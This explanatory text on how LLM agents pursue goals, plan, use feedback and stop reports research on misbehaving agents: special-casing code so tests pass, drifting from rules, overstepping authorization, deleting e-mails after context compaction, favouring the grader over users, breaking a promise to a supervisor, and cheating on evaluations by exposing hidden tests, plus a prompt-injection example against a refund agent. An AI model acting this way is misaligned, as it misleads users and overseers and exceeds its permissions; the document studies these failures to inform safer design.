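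| Place | What it might hold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | "Dates must be right for every customer" | The developer |
| User's request | "Fix the failing date test" | The user |
| Harness state | End when 12 of 12 tests pass | The developer or the user |
| Agent's notes | "1 test still failing" | The agent, or anyone who edits the file |
| Trained tendencies | A habit of getting tests to pass, which earned reward in training | Whoever trains the model |

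The repair described earlier satisfies all five. But the model could add one line to `parse_date` that returns 3 April 2026 whenever the input is exactly "03/04/2026". All 12 tests would then pass, which meets the harness's condition and, read literally, the user's request. The library would still parse "05/04/2026" as 4 May, so the edit violates the standing instructions and almost certainly isn't what the user had in mind. "Make the test pass" is a substitute for "make the code correct", and it is popular because a program can check it.

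Model developers try to settle some conflicts between instructions by training models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated fund manager. The system prompt told the model to maximise profit, and the next message, from the user, told it to minimise carbon emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. A developer who switches an agent to another model may therefore get the opposite behaviour from the same prompts.

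Standing instructions can also conflict with training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve feature requests in a row, with a rule in `AGENTS.md`, a project file that the harness copies into the system prompt. The rule either required passwords in the source code, for easier testing, or forbade them. The code contained comments with arguments against whichever rule applied. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the insecure rule more often as the run went on, but mostly kept the secure one. In a similar test about rechecking login tokens before sensitive operations, GPT-5 mini was breaking the insecure rule in every run by the ninth request.

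Some of those comments were made to look like notices from security reviewers or the legal department. An employee who read one might reasonably set aside an older instruction, so a violation doesn't always mean that a trained value has overridden the goal. The asymmetry is harder to explain this way, because agents mostly kept to the secure rules even when they faced hostile comments. The asymmetry isn't universal, though. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule and exported personal records without anonymising them.

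### Having a goal and being goal-directed

Typing "Fix the failing date test" into a chatbot gives it a goal in the sense that its prompt now contains one. Success rates don't settle whether a system works towards its goal, because they also depend on the model's ability. A strong model may succeed using little of its ability where a weak one fails using all of its own.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a definition that separates effort from ability. For them, goal-directedness is a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". If R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ the score from random choices, and R_c the score the model would get by using its measured abilities in full, then

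GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

A goal-directedness of 1 means the model used all of its relevant ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, a model using its full ability would average 18 cm, and the model's towers actually average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

The difficulty is finding R_c. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that split into parts, set in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. The researchers also had the model do only the measuring and recorded its errors. They used these errors to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully during the full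 task.

All the models compared took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Longer contexts didn't explain the shortfall, and telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. In the failing-test example, if a model could list every caller of `parse_date` when asked to do only that, but didn't look for them during a repair, it would show the same weakness.

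The models tested dated from early 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. If training rewarded short answers, a model that skips measurements could be pursuing a trained objective effectively. A low score would then be evidence that goals kept in two of the five places were competing, rather than that the model was weakly goal-directed in general.

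In a later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the goal inside a model. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes located the goal with an average error of less than two squares, and also recovered a rough map of the maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many of the errors were sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

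When a maze contained a key that opened nothing, the same model got distracted and picked it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. The probes also did not show that the goal information caused the model's moves. Altering the model's activity at a single layer did not affect its choices, but altering it at all layers at once did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model represents a goal than that this representation drives its behavior.

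### Goal drift

An agent can gradually depart from its goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a stock-trading simulation in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in a portfolio, and each stock suited either that goal or a competing one. The drift score was how far the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the assigned goal fell below the share in an undisturbed run. If the share was 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, the score was 0.2.

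In one set of runs, the agents received e-mails and news articles that favoured the competing goal but contained no instruction to switch to it. All four models drifted. When the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding a few sentences that began "Remember: your one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Some of the drift therefore probably came from how the agents interpreted the messages, since a fund manager whose investors keep complaining has some reason to think the instructions have changed.

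In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Across the models, failing to undo earlier work was a bigger problem than taking new wrong actions.

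Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, the agent drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. The agent drifted a lot when they replaced its earlier replies with nonsense, because it tended to continue the nonsense. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

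Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When exposed only to the e-mails and articles, these models showed almost no drift in 30 steps. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Some of the others stated the right goal but still kept the wrong stocks. The effect depends on the setting, since most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room where the agent only had to put patients in order. This matters in practice wherever a harness passes one model's history to another, as in a handoff or a switch to a cheaper model.

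An agent may also keep its goal and ignore its limits. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent that had to draft a follow-up e-mail could use the contact record it already had, or search a manager's mailbox for more material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of its runs and overstepped its limits in 57%. Llama 3.3 70B completed 63% and overstepped in 17%. Less capable models overstepped less partly because they did less overall. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task within bounds, so the overstepping was mostly avoidable. The rates don't carry over to ordinary use, since every task contained a tempting shortcut, and a human check of 20 tasks found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them.

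Testers have no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) attributes this to agents breaking a goal into smaller ones and adjusting these to circumstances. Adding the option `month_first` wasn't part of the request to fix one test, but few programmers would call it drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training a separate agent to watch the run and steer it back when it drifts, but that agent also needs a way to tell drift from adaptation.

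### What a summary leaves out

In the stock-trading experiments, the goal stayed in the prompt throughout. When the context is compacted, however, the summary may leave the goal out. Suppose the programmer had written "Fix the failing date test, but don't touch `orders.py`". A summary might read "Task: fix the date test. Day-first format done. `test_us_orders` now fails because of a call in `orders.py`." This summary is accurate and useful, but it omits the restriction, and the obvious next step is to edit `orders.py`.

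In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case after a report that an agent had deleted someone's e-mails. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, in response to messages such as "continue", it deleted e-mails in 30 of the 100. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted e-mails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. In one session, the summary also changed the goal from suggesting deletions to making them. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

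Whether a rule survives compaction depends largely on where it is kept. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) put the same company rules in different places, compacted the history and then asked the agent for something the rules forbade. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's memory, and 33 when it came from a tool. Chen used very short summaries, which probably caused more of the rules to be lost.

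Chen also swapped the models that wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who tests only the model that acts could miss this difference.

Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. Although the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints, the average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each summary builds on the one before, so the losses accumulate. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Scores on the tasks mostly held up because the agent could reread its files to see what it was building.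 In these runs the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have started it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the next summary kept 81% of the users' requirements. Wang and colleagues had found an average of only 17%, but they mostly used smaller models and inserted their instructions into long, unrelated histories. The real sessions are the better guide to ordinary coding work. In them, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

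A fairly simple remedy is to store the rules outside the history and add them again after each compaction. Wang and colleagues did this with a program that extracts constraints from the conversation, and more than 90% of them survived. When Chen kept the rules out of the summary in this way, violations fell to zero, and the change added about 47 tokens. The Ralph loop protects anything in `PROMPT.md` in the same way, since every pass starts by reading the original file.

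### Training and the grader

Compacting an agent's context does not change the tendencies in the model's weights. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever a grader scores highly, so a model might learn to satisfy the grader rather than the user. These two goals are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If f is a style, the measure of reward-seeking is

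rate of f when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of f when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

A positive result means that the model favours the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that they could still detect changes in styles that were already very common or very rare. They first tried the method on models they had trained to favour a known party, and it usually identified the right one. It did worst on the model trained to favour users, which still favoured the grader on three of four tests.

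They then applied the method to four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. Later snapshots sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%.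 The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the drop when the grader seemed to reward honesty.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for what its grader rewards. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is in the released version of o3, or in models trained differently. For the agent repairing `parse_date`, the tendency would matter most where the twelve tests don't match the correct behaviour, since graders in training often run similar tests.

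### Does an agent have goals of its own?

The main argument for saying so is about prediction. Arike and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals when this helps to predict its behaviour, whatever is happening inside it. On this view, there is some reason to call a tendency the agent's own if it appears in no prompt and recurs across tasks. The late o3 snapshot's pull towards the grader and GPT-5 mini's resistance to insecure rules both fit that description.

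Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue against inferring goals from behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary of the argument, behavioural measures become unreliable when a goal is vague or underspecified, or when the agent is uncertain. For example, the one-line edit that handles only "03/04/2026" is equally consistent with aiming to pass the tests and aiming to finish quickly. Højmark and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by changing one suspected cause and observing whether the behaviour changes. But they too treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task rather than a fixed trait.

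Instability is probably the more serious objection. In the stock-trading runs, a weaker model's history redirected several stronger models, and in Chen's experiment the choice of summariser changed whether the same model kept to a rule. Calling a goal the model's own seems strained when another model's paragraph can replace it. The objection applies less to the trained tendencies because they persist when the text changes, although their strength varies with the task.

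A developer can often leave the question open and ask where the behaviour comes from. If the agent special-cased the date because the harness's end condition mentioned only the tests, a better condition may prevent it. If the behaviour comes from the model's weights, new wording may suppress it in one project, but the same model will still have the tendency in the next.

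## How do agents plan, and what does feedback from the environment add?

An agent with a clear goal still has to turn it into actions. It can choose them one at a time, write a full plan first, keep and revise a task list, or delegate parts of the job to other agents. It will make mistakes with any of these methods, and even rare ones add up on a long task. Environment feedback lets the agent find and fix some of them before they spoil the result.

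### Four ways to plan

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in 2022. It is the ordinary agent loop, except that the model writes a little reasoning before each action. The repair of `parse_date` might start like this:

| Written reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The date came out as 4 March, so the code may read the month first | Read `dates.py` | The format is month first |
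| Swapping day and month should fix it | Edit the format | File saved |
| Other code may use this function | Run the tests | `test_us_orders` fails on "12/25/2025" |
| `orders.py` passes American dates, so the function needs an option | Add `month_first` | File saved |

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on questions that took several Wikipedia searches to answer, then read a sample of the failures. When the model could only reason, it invented facts in 56% of its sampled failures. With ReAct, it invented facts in none of them, but in 23% the searches returned nothing useful.

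The model can instead write a complete plan before it acts:

```
1. Find the date format in dates.py
2. Change it to day first
3. Run the 12 tests
4. Report the result
```

The harness, or a cheaper model, then works through the lines in order. A person can correct the plan before anything changes, and the method can use far fewer tokens. ReWOO, a 2023 system whose plans had blanks for later results, used about a fifth of the tokens that ReAct needed on a question-answering test. In this example, `test_us_orders` fails at line 3. The plan has no line for that, so the agent must either report a failure or plan again.

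A revisable task list is a compromise. The agent writes a plan, ticks off what it has done and adds items when it learns something:

```
[x] Make parse_date read the day first
[x] Run the 12 tests
[ ] Add a month_first option    (new: test_us_orders failed)
[ ] Switch it on in orders.py   (new)
[ ] Run the 12 tests again      (new)
```

The main agent might delegate the search for every call to `parse_date` and the date format at each one to a sub-agent. The sub-agent searches forty files and returns three lines, including one for `orders.py` with American dates. The main agent can then add the option before it runs any tests. If the sub-agent misses `orders.py`, the main agent will plan from an incomplete list and find the gap only when the test fails.

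Current coding agents mix these methods. Codex and Claude Code both choose their next tool calls based on the latest results, much as ReAct does, and also offer a planning mode, task lists and sub-agents. Plain ReAct is still used in testing. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, used a ReAct harness to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes a much longer run that relied on a written plan. Choi, who works at OpenAI, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty project and asked for a design tool. The agent ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. One file held the specification and the conditions for being done. Another divided the work into milestones, with commands to check each one and a rule that the agent had to fix any failure before moving on.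 This second file also recorded past decisions so that the agent wouldn't keep reversing them. The agent followed operating instructions in a third file and logged its progress in a fourth.

Choi credits the files with keeping the agent on task. That is plausible, since instructions are easily lost when the history is compacted, but Choi made only one run and didn't compare it with a run without the files. Choi also concedes that the design tool wasn't ready for production.

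### Does a written plan show what drives the agent?

Anthropic advises developers to show an agent's planning steps for transparency. A written plan affects the agent's later actions because the model rereads it as it works. If someone deleted the line "Run the 12 tests" from the plan, the agent might well skip the tests. The plan is much weaker evidence of why the model chose those lines than of what the agent will do.

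In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models picked (A) more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025 by adding hints to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Models can also do some of their work without writing it down.

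A plan is still useful as a list of intentions to compare with the log of tool calls. If the plan contains the line "find every caller of `parse_date`", a person can check the log for that search. But a person can't tell from either one whether the agent added `month_first` out of concern for American customers or just to get a test to pass.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Anthropic warns that autonomy brings "the potential for compounding errors", and a simple model shows how quickly they compound. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails independently with probability e, and one failed step ruins the whole task. The chance of success is

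P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the probability of getting every step right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore fail nearly two out of three 100-step tasks.

Now suppose that feedback reveals a share c of the errors and that the agent repairs every error it finds. Only e(1 − c) of the steps leave an error behind, so

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

If feedback catches nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

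| Share of errors caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 138 |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 693 |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 6,931 |

Catching nine errors in ten therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. A model that made a tenth as many errors would have the same effect, but a developer can usually write a test suite sooner than obtain such a model. The calculation assumes that every caught error is repaired. If only 80% of repairs worked, the share of errors caught and repaired would drop from 90% to 72%, and success over 100 steps would drop to about 76%.

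### Where the independence assumption fails

One error often makes the next more likely. If an agent wrongly concludes early on that all the shop's customers write dates the British way, it will probably repeat the mistake in every file it touches. Akshit Sinha and colleagues measured this effect more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models the plan and all the facts, so that the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Many models still became less accurate as the task went on, and they made more errors when the history already contained some. Larger models still showed this effect of earlier errors, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

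Other errors hardly matter, such as opening the wrong file, which loses the agent one step. But an agent that deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to recover. The formula assumes that either error makes the task fail, so it overstates the effect of harmless errors, and repair can't help with irreversible ones.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose steps succeed 99% of the time on average, but 99.9% of the time on half of the tasks and 98.1% on the rest. Over 100 steps, the agent completes about 90% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones. That averages to 53%, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% chance of success. Real results look even more divided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another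 third. METR runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have come out all successes or all failures.

If failures were due to chance, running the agent again would be an easy fix, but it wouldn't have helped on tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

Feedback has the same limitation. A test suite that misses one kind of error will keep missing it, so the tenth of errors that survive aren't a random sample. If no test in the date library covers leap years, the agent can get leap years wrong in every function and still pass every test.

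### Outside checks and self-review

Feedback from the environment can give a model information it didn't have. A model that only rereads its own answer still has only the information that led to any mistake in it. A compiler reports an undefined variable that the model missed, a test runs `parse_date` on an actual string, and a database query shows whether the $180 refund is on record. Anthropic considers it crucial for agents to get this kind of "ground truth" at each step.

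In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can improve its answers by reviewing them. They had a model answer a question, look for problems in its answer and then answer again. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had found that self-review improved answers, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, a form of outside feedback that an agent doesn't have on a real task.

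A little arithmetic explains why a good model can lose by reviewing itself. Let a be its accuracy before the review, g the share of wrong answers that the review puts right, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

a + (1 − a)g − ab,

so the review helps only if (1 − a)g is greater than ab. For a model that is right 95% of the time, g has to be more than 19 times b. Even a reviewer that rarely spoils a right answer can do net harm, because there are so many right answers to spoil.

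Training has since made models better at correcting themselves. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach models to improve on a first attempt. Before the training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on a mathematics test fell by 11.2 percentage points on its second attempt. After the training, it rose by 4.4. Reasoning models released since late 2024 routinely check and revise their working before they answer. Huang and colleagues' claim that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning is no longer true of mathematics and programming.

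However, the newer models learned this with outside feedback, because their training rewarded them when a program confirmed the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than humans. Self-review is therefore probably least reliable on tasks where nothing else can check the work, which is where a developer would most like to use it.

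Models may also rely too much on their own text. In a 2025 study of 14 open models without special training in reasoning, Ken Tsui found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. The models evidently could fix the mistakes but needed a prompt to do so. A failing test gives a coding agent that prompt, as well as new information.

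### Late, partial and wrong feedback

The simple formula assumes that an error is found before the agent builds on it. If the full test suite takes forty minutes and the agent makes ten edits before running it, a failure could come from any of the ten, and later edits may depend on the bad one. Choi's milestones address this by keeping each piece of work small enough to check before the next begins. Milestones don't help when feedback arrives after the run has ended. For example, if a bank rejects a refund two days after the shop's agent sent it, the developer has to provide some way to start another run.

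Partial feedback is more common, and easier to overlook. Twelve passing tests show only that `parse_date` works on the inputs in those tests. Anthropic says automated tests help verify that code works, but people still need to review whether it fits the wider system. METR found that agents' measured performance dropped substantially when its researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

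Wrong feedback can be worse than none, because it gives the agent a reason to change something that already works. A test that fails at random might lead an agent to rewrite a correct function. Wrong feedback can also hide a failure. If a tool reports "saved" before it has written the file, the agent moves on with nothing saved. Developers can prevent some errors by redesigning the tools. Anthropic's engineers found that the model in a coding agent they were building made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after the agent changed folders. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the model then used it without error.

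An agent can also tamper with the source of its feedback. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Neither the agent nor its testers can tell from the resulting score whether the work is right, so METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR counted these runs.

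### Feedback that an attacker has planted

Agents read web pages, e-mails, code comments and other material that strangers may have written, and the harness puts all of it in the same prompt as the user's request. In a prompt injection, which Willison named in 2022, an attacker hides text that looks like an instruction in this material, hoping the model will follow it. The refund agent's obvious weak point is the customer's message. A successful attack might cause the agent to refund a kettle that nobody bought, and staff would not have to approve the payment if the price were under $100.

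Calculations that treat errors as random are a poor guide to how reliable an agent is against attackers. An agent that handles 99% of hostile messages correctly can still be compromised, because an attacker can send hundreds of variations and needs only one to work. Retrying the step doesn't help much, because the planted text is still in the prompt.

Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's instructions, and some harnesses filter incoming text, but neither defence is dependable. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Limits enforced by ordinary code are more reliable, since an agent without a payment tool can't make a payment whatever it reads.

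The planning method also affects what planted text can do. If an agent writes its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness permits only the actions in that plan, planted text can't add a new action. It may still alter the contents of an e-mail that the plan already includes. An agent that plans one step at a time, as in ReAct, lacks this protection because what it reads can change its next action. To guard against planted text, developers have to give up some of the benefit of genuine feedback.

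### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how far agents have come on long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t,

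log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The fit gives α and β for each model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, having doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, in which public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the frontier at about a working week, which overstates the 27-hour figure.

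A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so Choi's 25-hour run doesn't show a 25-hour horizon. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier fixes.

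A 27-hour horizon describes tasks that a model fails half the time, so it doesn't mean that a company can safely hand over a day's work. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant chance of failure per minute, the continuous version of the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, fits METR's earlier data quite well. If it holds, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. Nobody has measured the 99% figure directly. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper estimated in a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026) that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths.

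The same author explained that the individual estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to operate a computer by sight.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the previous set had an expert's value instead of a usable measurement, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the older results under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time is considerably more certain than any model's time horizon.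 It changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differed in difficulty for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although METR's chart shows the two as equal advances.

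The biggest reservation is about work that has no automatic check. In November, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR has few tasks of this kind and can't yet fit a trend to them.

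Results from inside companies also suggest that agents do worse on real work than METR's horizons imply. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon should do far better than that on METR's tasks of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam converted scores from a different index and the companies' tasks aren't METR's. It is still believable that horizons are shorter on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual jobs from the research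 group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

METR's description of its tasks explains much of the gap. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares the agent with a newcomer who has little background knowledge. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project, and an agent that misunderstands the conversations or the project may get no error message to correct it.

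## How does the loop decide whether to continue or stop?

After every step, the harness uses a stop condition to determine whether to call the model again or end the loop. The condition may depend on the model's text, its tool calls, a counter or test results, and these can lead to different decisions. For example, one harness might end the date repair when the model writes that the code should work now, while another would continue until all 12 tests had passed.

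### What the harness reads

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) classifies agent frameworks by the signal that determines whether the loop continues. The table gives one real rule for each kind of signal.

| What the harness reads | A real rule | How the date repair would end |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase in the text | CAMEL stops when a message contains `CAMEL_TASK_DONE` | The model puts the phrase in its closing message |
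| The absence of tool calls | OpenAI's Agents SDK stops at text of the required type without tool calls | The model writes its closing message |
| A "finish" tool | In smolagents, the model has to return its answer through the tool `final_answer` | The model calls the tool with its account of the repair |
| Typed program state | LlamaIndex Workflows stops when a step returns a `StopEvent` | Code counts 12 passing tests and returns the event |
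| A hard limit | Semantic Kernel stops after 5 iterations by default | Five iterations go by, whatever the tests show |
| A mixture | Vercel's AI SDK stops when the model requests no more tools, or after 20 steps by default | Whichever comes first |

A stop phrase is easy to add but unreliable. If the harness looks for it anywhere in a message, a model that writes "I will output `CAMEL_TASK_DONE` once the tests pass" ends the run too early. If the model finishes but omits the phrase, the run has no normal way to end.

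Checking for tool calls avoids both problems, since every output either contains one or doesn't. But it treats all plain text alike, so "All 12 tests pass", "Which date format do your customers use?" and "Next I'll run the tests" would each end the loop. A finish tool lets the model write plain text without ending the loop, and its arguments can carry the answer in a fixed format. The harness then needs a rule for plain text that arrives without a tool call, such as sending a reminder to continue.

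The phrase, the missing tool call and the finish tool are all completion signals, because the model produces them. As with routing in a control graph, typed program state is independent of the model only if code or the environment wrote it, so a `done` field that the model fills in is another completion signal. A hard limit gives no information about the task. It ends loops that nothing else has ended, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) cites LangChain's warning that disabling its cap may cause infinite loops.

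### Most frameworks rely on the model

In August and September 2026, Wang and colleagues examined the documentation of 17 widely used frameworks to find out how each decides whether to continue. Thirteen rely on a signal from the model. Six of these use the absence of tool calls, three use a finish tool, two use a phrase, and two don't document the exact signal. Another three frameworks rely on the program's own state or a counter. The documentation of the last, CrewAI, describes a cap but no rule for normal completion.

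The researchers picked the frameworks to cover the field rather than at random, so the count isn't an estimate for all frameworks. The count also depends on how developers typically use each framework. LangGraph is among the 13 because its ready-made agent stops when there are no tool calls, although a developer can also build a graph that stops based on program state.

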